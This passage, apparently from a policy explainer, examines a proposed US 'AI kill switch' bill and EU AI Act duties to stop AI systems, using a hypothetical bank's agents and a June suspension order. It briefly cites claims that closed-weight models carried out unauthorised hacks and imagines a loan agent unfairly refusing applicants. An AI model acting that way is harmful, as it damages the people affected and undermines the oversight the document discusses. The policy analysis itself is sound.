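AWS probably counts as a covered company in its own right, because it operates powerful models and sells access to them through Bedrock. If Homeland Security ordered only Anthropic to stop Claude on an AI Factory in the bank's building, Anthropic might have to ask AWS, as it did in June. An order to AWS would avoid that step, because AWS runs the machines.

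Rules are harder to write for air-gapped systems. Google sells its air-gapped cloud on the promise that it never needs to connect to Google. If CISA required Google to be able to stop inference there, Google would have to add a connection, a lease that expires, or someone on site to carry out its orders. A connection would defeat the purpose of the air gap. CISA could exempt these sites, since the draft tells it to consider how models are deployed.

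The draft would also require CISA to consider how a company makes its weights available, but no rule can add a switch to copies that people have already downloaded. Lieu has concentrated on models whose makers keep the weights. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he is quoted as saying that "advanced closed-weight models" were already carrying out unauthorised hacks.

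### Arguments for and against the bill

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that Nextgov quoted that nobody should deploy advanced models without "a reliable off switch". *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes a supporter who points out that no law guarantees that the makers of the most powerful models can shut them down. It quotes another who expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers from those that can't.

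In *AI Already Too Powerful*, Lieu argues for agreed steps between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, because "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The June order supports this. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies didn't review the order before it went out, and that a Commerce official said the law didn't require such a review. Six days later, the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) still relied on public accounts and experts to describe the order's legal basis. Anthropic objected to the order but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

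Critics worry that a shutdown would harm customers. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration in the cybersecurity and tech industries, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the bill could also interrupt businesses. A mistaken order that stopped the bank's fraud-screening agent would cost the bank £5,000 an hour, as assumed earlier. If the vendor took the full 48 hours to object and the Secretary took the full five days to answer, the bank would lose £840,000. It probably couldn't recover this from Anthropic, whose standard terms exclude liability for suspensions.

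The June order may have been a mistake. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reported that government researchers had tested Fable's safeguards and agreed they were very strong. A new classifier now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. If the government had asked for the classifier first, customers might have kept the model.

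The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) suggests a more dramatic objection, that the switch itself could cause the disaster. The objection has some basis, because an attacker who gained control of a required switch could stop hospitals' and power companies' agents at the same moment. The draft tells CISA to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the vendor often couldn't tell the government which agents would be dangerous to stop.

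The bill's requirement to suspend individual accounts could reduce all these harms. If a vendor can stop one customer's agent, officials have less reason to order it to stop a whole model. But a vendor facing a penalty of $20 million a day might cut off too many accounts if it was unsure which ones an order covered.

### The EU's split between provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act requires both the vendor (the "provider") and the customer (the "deployer") to be able to stop a high-risk system. These duties, like the duty to report incidents, don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

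The build-repair agent isn't a high-risk system. But suppose the bank also buys an agent that assesses people's loan applications and runs it on its own servers. The Act treats such an agent as high-risk, so three of its articles would apply.

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the agent so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Only freezing the text on the screen wouldn't be enough. For the loan agent, a safe state might mean that no customer is left with only part of a loan. The vendor can build the stop procedure into the agent or specify measures for the bank to put in place.

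Article 26 requires the bank to monitor how the agent works and to appoint people with the training and authority to oversee it. If the bank has reason to think the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it has to suspend use of the agent and inform the vendor and the authorities.

Under Article 20, a vendor that has reason to think its agent breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the organisations using it. Withdrawal, as the Act defines it, keeps a product from reaching new customers, so it wouldn't stop the bank's copy. A recall includes taking existing copies out of service, though the vendor may have to rely on the bank to do that.

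#### Why the split helps

Suppose the loan agent starts refusing everyone from one district. The bank would see the complaints first and could stop its own copy within seconds. The vendor might learn from another bank that the fault was in the latest version, and could then warn all its customers. The Act requires each of them to act on what it knows, using the controls it has. The American bill places no duty on the bank, so an order to the vendor could fail if only the bank could stop the agent.

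The same division suits an agent its vendor can't see. Anthropic couldn't have stopped Claude on the military's networks, but the people running those networks could have. The AI Act wouldn't have required them to, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

#### Where it leaves gaps

If the vendor recalls the loan agent but the bank disagrees that it is dangerous and keeps it running, Article 20 gives the vendor no power to make the bank turn it off. A national authority can order either of them to act, but may give them up to 15 working days to comply. Both have a reason to cooperate sooner, because penalties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

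The Act also has no separate role for the infrastructure operator. AWS could be the only company able to stop the model in the bank's building, but it would have no duty under these three articles if it neither supplied nor used the loan agent. The bank would need a contract requiring AWS to stop the model on request.

The split can disappear if the bank builds the loan agent itself from a general-purpose product such as Claude Managed Agents. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The bank would then have the duties of both provider and deployer, although Anthropic would still control the model. Anthropic would have to cooperate with the bank unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The Act calls for a written agreement between the two companies on the technical access and other help the bank needs, and the bank should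 use it to settle how quickly Anthropic will stop inference when the bank asks.
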